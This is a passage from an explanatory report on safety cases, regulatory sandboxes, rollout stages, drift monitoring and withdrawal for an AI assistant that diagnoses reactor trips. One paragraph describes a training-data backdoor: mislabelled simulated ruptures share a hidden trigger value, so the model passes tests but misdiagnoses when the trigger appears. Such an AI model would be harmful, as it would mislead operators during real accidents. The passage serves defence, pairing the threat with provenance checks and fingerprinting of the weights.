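Participants in the 2023 trial wanted users to distrust the AI at first and challenge it. According to ONR and the Environment Agency, they also recognised that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. That would undermine operators' checks on the AI, because operators who must explain rejecting its advice but not accepting it have a reason to accept. The owner can avoid this by asking for the same short record in both cases.

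### Protecting the data and the updates

A data diode protects the plant from the assistant, but it does not stop false plant readings from reaching the assistant. It also does not protect the assistant's software updates, because a technician has to carry each one in.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that an attacker can exploit a model's training data. For example, someone could add simulated ruptures labelled as small leaks, all with the same unusual value on one minor signal. The trained network would pass ordinary tests and fail only when that value appeared. The owner therefore needs to know where every run in the training data came from and who could have changed it. A digital fingerprint of the weights file can reveal later tampering, but only if the correct fingerprint reaches the plant separately from the file.

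In the US, 10 CFR 73.54 requires plants to protect certain digital systems from cyberattack. According to the security company Xage, plants use two documents alongside this binding rule, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 and the industry's NEI 08-09. The example assistant's connection to plant instruments is a good reason to protect it to the same standard, even though an owner might argue that the rule doesn't cover it because it has no credited safety function.

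In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies ask owners to understand the AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely. The principles are not binding or specific to nuclear power. They support one-way links but do not specify how much evidence a nuclear regulator should require.

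### What regulators learned from mock safety cases

No regulator has published its assessment of a real safety case for a system like the example assistant. The closest substitutes are the mock cases from regulatory sandboxes.

#### The UK sandboxes

The 2023 trial covered AI for structural inspection and for a robot that handles radioactive material inside a sealed box. Regulators, plant companies and AI specialists chose four topics for each application and discussed what evidence they would need. They did not think anyone could yet quantify the AI component's reliability, and some feared that doing so would encourage the wrong behaviour. They recommended freezing the model and controlling every modification.

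ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports a second trial, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026. Two companies brought AI that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds, and two others, Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, brought AI that characterises and sorts radioactive waste. Four regulators took part, along with specialists from the University of York and elsewhere. The participants began with two-hour online sessions, then held half-day workshops, and finally spent full days together in person on parts of a mock case. The mock case's three main claims were that the requirements were sufficiently defined, that the system met them initially, and that it would continue to meet them.

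The trial found no fundamental conflict between these uses and existing British regulation. ONR adds that this is not a formal regulatory position and that safety would depend on the detailed design.

The conventional check in the waste-sorting system can catch some of the model's errors but not others. The model detects about 80 per cent of the target items, while people sorting by hand currently send no items to the wrong place. A separate radiation detector checks the items the model picks out. As described, this would catch an item picked out wrongly but not one the model had missed. The radiation rule in the example assistant has the same limitation, because it can block a false "small coolant leak" but not a false "uncomplicated trip".

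The results transfer only partly to a control room. ONR notes that a person can easily check a defect that narrow AI has marked on an X-ray image. The image stays the same during the check, but a reactor's condition keeps changing after a trip.

#### The RegLab cycle

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's International RegLab Project, which also produced the earlier finding on data assurance, studied a use much closer to control room advice. Its first cycle, from August to October 2025, examined AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. Bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US supported the work, and plant companies and technology developers also took part. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants turned a problem statement into a use case and a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards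 and environmental protection, then examined both over two workshops.

The participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety consequences are high. OECD NEA reports that they wanted AI to give justifications that others can measure and audit, but still regarded defence in depth as the foundation. As the earlier example of falling pressure showed, an accurate explanation can accompany a wrong diagnosis. In a safety case, an explanation can therefore help show that a crew can check the advice, but not that the advice is right.

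Workshop participants considered whether AI could justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Nuclear News reports that they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. They suggested confirming the AI's output with fixed rules or physics models, or using the AI only as a second analysis beside conventional methods. They also wanted tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. The layers around the example assistant follow the same pattern.

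RegLab's report recommends working groups to write guidance on verification and validation, the practical limits of AI, and managing the remaining risks. Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, listed three more cycles for 2026 and 2027, on operational support, AI in preparing safety cases, and cybersecurity. They stressed that a sandbox is neither a short cut through regulation nor an endorsement of a technology.

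The sandboxes are good evidence of what regulators will ask, but they provide little evidence that any particular system is safe, because the participants assessed proposals on paper and the organisers wrote the reports. Neither RegLab's first cycle nor the UK trials tested whether a control room crew would catch a wrong diagnosis.

### Whether a score can replace the argument

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages. For conventional equipment, safety engineers also use a short score called the safety integrity level, which corresponds to a range of failure rates. For equipment that acts only on demand, the lowest level allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100. The 2023 sandbox report mentions unsuccessful attempts to assign such levels to AI. These attempts face the difficulty, described earlier, of estimating a failure probability.

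Steinmetz and colleagues avoid this difficulty by scoring how much developers know about a system and how much they have done to make it trustworthy. Their Trust Calibration Maturity Model has five dimensions, each with four levels. A system reaches a level only if it meets all of that level's criteria. The example assistant might score as follows before a security team has tried to attack it.

| Dimension | Level | What it still lacks for the next level |
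|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 3 | Known performance in every relevant condition, including real accidents |
| Bias and robustness | 3 | Measurement of all known weaknesses, and criteria for retraining |
| Transparency | 2 | A systematic study of how the network reaches its answers |
| Safety and security | 2 | Deliberate attempts to attack and misuse it |
| Usability | 3 | A display adapted to individual users |

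The average of 2.6 has no useful meaning, because a clear display cannot make up for a missing security test. The performance score can also mislead, because a model that is wrong half the time can score well if its developers have measured its error rate thoroughly. Steinmetz and colleagues intend the scale to show how well a system's performance is known, and they do not expect every system to reach level 4. An owner can use the scale to find missing work but should not treat it as a pass mark.

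The University of York's AMLAS method, which participants in the second UK trial studied, produces a safety argument instead of a score. It takes developers through the requirements, data, training, testing and installation of a machine-learning component, and they build part of the argument at each stage. The argument takes longer to read than a table of levels, but a reviewer can challenge a particular step. For the example assistant, the decision to go ahead should be based on an argument of this kind, and the maturity scale can serve as a checklist.

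### Releasing the assistant in stages

Even a good safety case relies mostly on simulations, so the owner should start with a use in which errors cannot reach the crew. ONR and the Environment Agency recommend a staged introduction and suggest running the AI in parallel with another model or a benchmark. No nuclear rule prescribes the stages below, and all their figures are invented. The stages assume the owner has six similar units and has adopted the design that hides the AI's answer until the crew makes its own diagnosis.

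| Stage | Who sees the answer | Conditions for starting | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running at six units | Engineers, after the event is over | The software, off-nominal and security tests are complete. | The link loses data, or a signal means something different from what the model expects. |
| Limited advice at one unit | The crew, after its own diagnosis | At least 12 real trips without an unexplained error, and a successful crew test | The assistant displays a wrong diagnosis, or the crew falls behind in its procedure because of the screen. |
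| Full use at six units | The crews, after their own diagnoses | One year of limited advice, including at least one real trip, and training for every crew | Any reason from the earlier stages, or drift beyond the tested range |

During silent running, the computer stores each answer in a log that the control room cannot open. The owner should decide beforehand that this log is a test record and not a plant instrument. Otherwise, someone may ask why nobody acted on a correct diagnosis, even though the crew could not see it.

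If each unit trips once a year, which is more often than the US average, it will take two years to collect 12 trips. Correct answers on all 12 would still be compatible with an error rate of 22 per cent. Probably none of the trips will be a tube rupture. Silent running therefore mainly tests the installation: whether all 40 signals arrive, whether their units and timing are right, and whether real trips look like simulated ones.

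If the assistant abstains on three or more of 12 ordinary trips, the plant's data probably differ from the training data. In its tests, the assistant abstained needlessly on about 1 trip in 20. At that rate, that many abstentions would happen by chance only 2 per cent of the time.

The limited stage adds even less evidence, since a single unit may trip only once during it. It mainly helps by exposing fewer crews to an unforeseen mistake. The same stages would produce far more evidence about an alarm filter that is used on every shift.

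Even a good system makes occasional errors, so stopping after one wrong diagnosis may be unnecessary. An unnecessary stop does little harm, though, because the crew can work without the assistant. ONR suggests strict controls while a system's reliability is uncertain, with some relaxation as experience grows. That relaxation would not extend to showing the answer before the crew makes its own diagnosis, which would be a new use.

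### What to settle before the first day

#### Monitoring for drift

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, in which the plant's data no longer resemble the original data, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents what happens in the plant. An assistant that runs only after a trip makes too few diagnoses for its owner to detect either kind of drift by counting errors, the usual method, so the owner has to monitor the assistant's inputs instead.

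Suppose engineers compare the weekly average of each signal at full power with the value in the training data. For steam pressure, the weekly averages normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 megapascals. As deposits build up in the steam generators, the pressure falls by 0.005 megapascals a month. After a year, it is 0.06 megapascals lower, or three standard deviations, and the software alerts the engineers. They then apply the same shift to the simulated ruptures and count how many diagnoses change. If none do, they record the result and continue monitoring the signals.

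The alert limit matters because 40 comparisons a week add up to 2,080 a year. If the averages follow a bell curve, chance alone would cause about six alerts a year with a limit of three standard deviations. With a limit of two, it would cause about 95, and the engineers would soon stop investigating them. This monitoring covers only normal operation, so engineers should also replay every real trip in the simulator and compare the signals.

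Adelard describes a choice that developers face much earlier, between training data that closely match today's plant and a wider range of data. Closely matched data may make the model more accurate now but more sensitive to drift. A wider range may make the model last longer but reduce its accuracy somewhat. For an assistant that may be in use for years before its first tube rupture, the wider range is probably the better choice.

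#### Retraining and other changes

No one should be able to retrain the example assistant on their own. The supplier can propose a new version, a separate team can test it on new runs, and the plant's engineering organisation can decide whether to install it. ONR emphasises that the plant company remains legally accountable even if a contractor does the work. The company therefore needs staff who can question the supplier and a contract that gives them access to the evidence. A supplier that treats its training data as a trade secret may be unable to provide enough evidence.

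ONR does not expect complete revalidation after every change, but asks companies to decide beforehand how they will judge its effects.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Does it reopen the licensing question? |
|---|---|---|
| An identical replacement screen | Display and connection | No |
| A new type of pressure transmitter | Signal comparison and simulated events with the new response | Only if the assistant's answers change |
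| New weights | All tests of the model, and crew tests if it makes new kinds of error | Yes, repeat the screening |
| A lower threshold for naming an event | Off-nominal and scenario tests, and crew tests if more wrong answers appear | Yes |
| Use at another unit | Signal comparison, simulated events and silent running | Yes, for that unit |
| New steam generators | New simulations, retraining and all tests | Yes |
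| Showing the answer before the crew's diagnosis | Crew tests and human reliability analysis | Yes, including the safety classification |

A plant that reopens the question may not need to apply for permission. In the US, it would repeat its screening under 10 CFR 50.59, and its earlier conclusion might still hold.

The recommendation from the 2023 sandbox was to assume that the existing training data are no longer adequate when a system moves to another unit. After its later trial, ONR still called for revalidation but expected that experience from the first use could speed up the next.

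#### Withdrawing the assistant

Retraining and retesting can take months, so the quick response to a serious fault is to switch the assistant off. The shift manager should be able to do this at any time without giving a reason. Switching it back on should require approval from the engineers responsible for the safety case.

Some conditions should automatically lead to the assistant's withdrawal. The computer can block startup if the fingerprint of the weights is wrong. Engineers should withdraw the assistant if drift exceeds the range they have tested, the plant changes in a way the training data do not cover, crews get slower at diagnosing events unaided, or the supplier can no longer investigate faults.

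Before first use, the owner should practise withdrawing the assistant by switching it off without warning and having a crew handle an event without it. If managers later resist switching it off because crews now need it, the plant is relying on it for safety, and the claim that the assistant has no safety function is no longer true.
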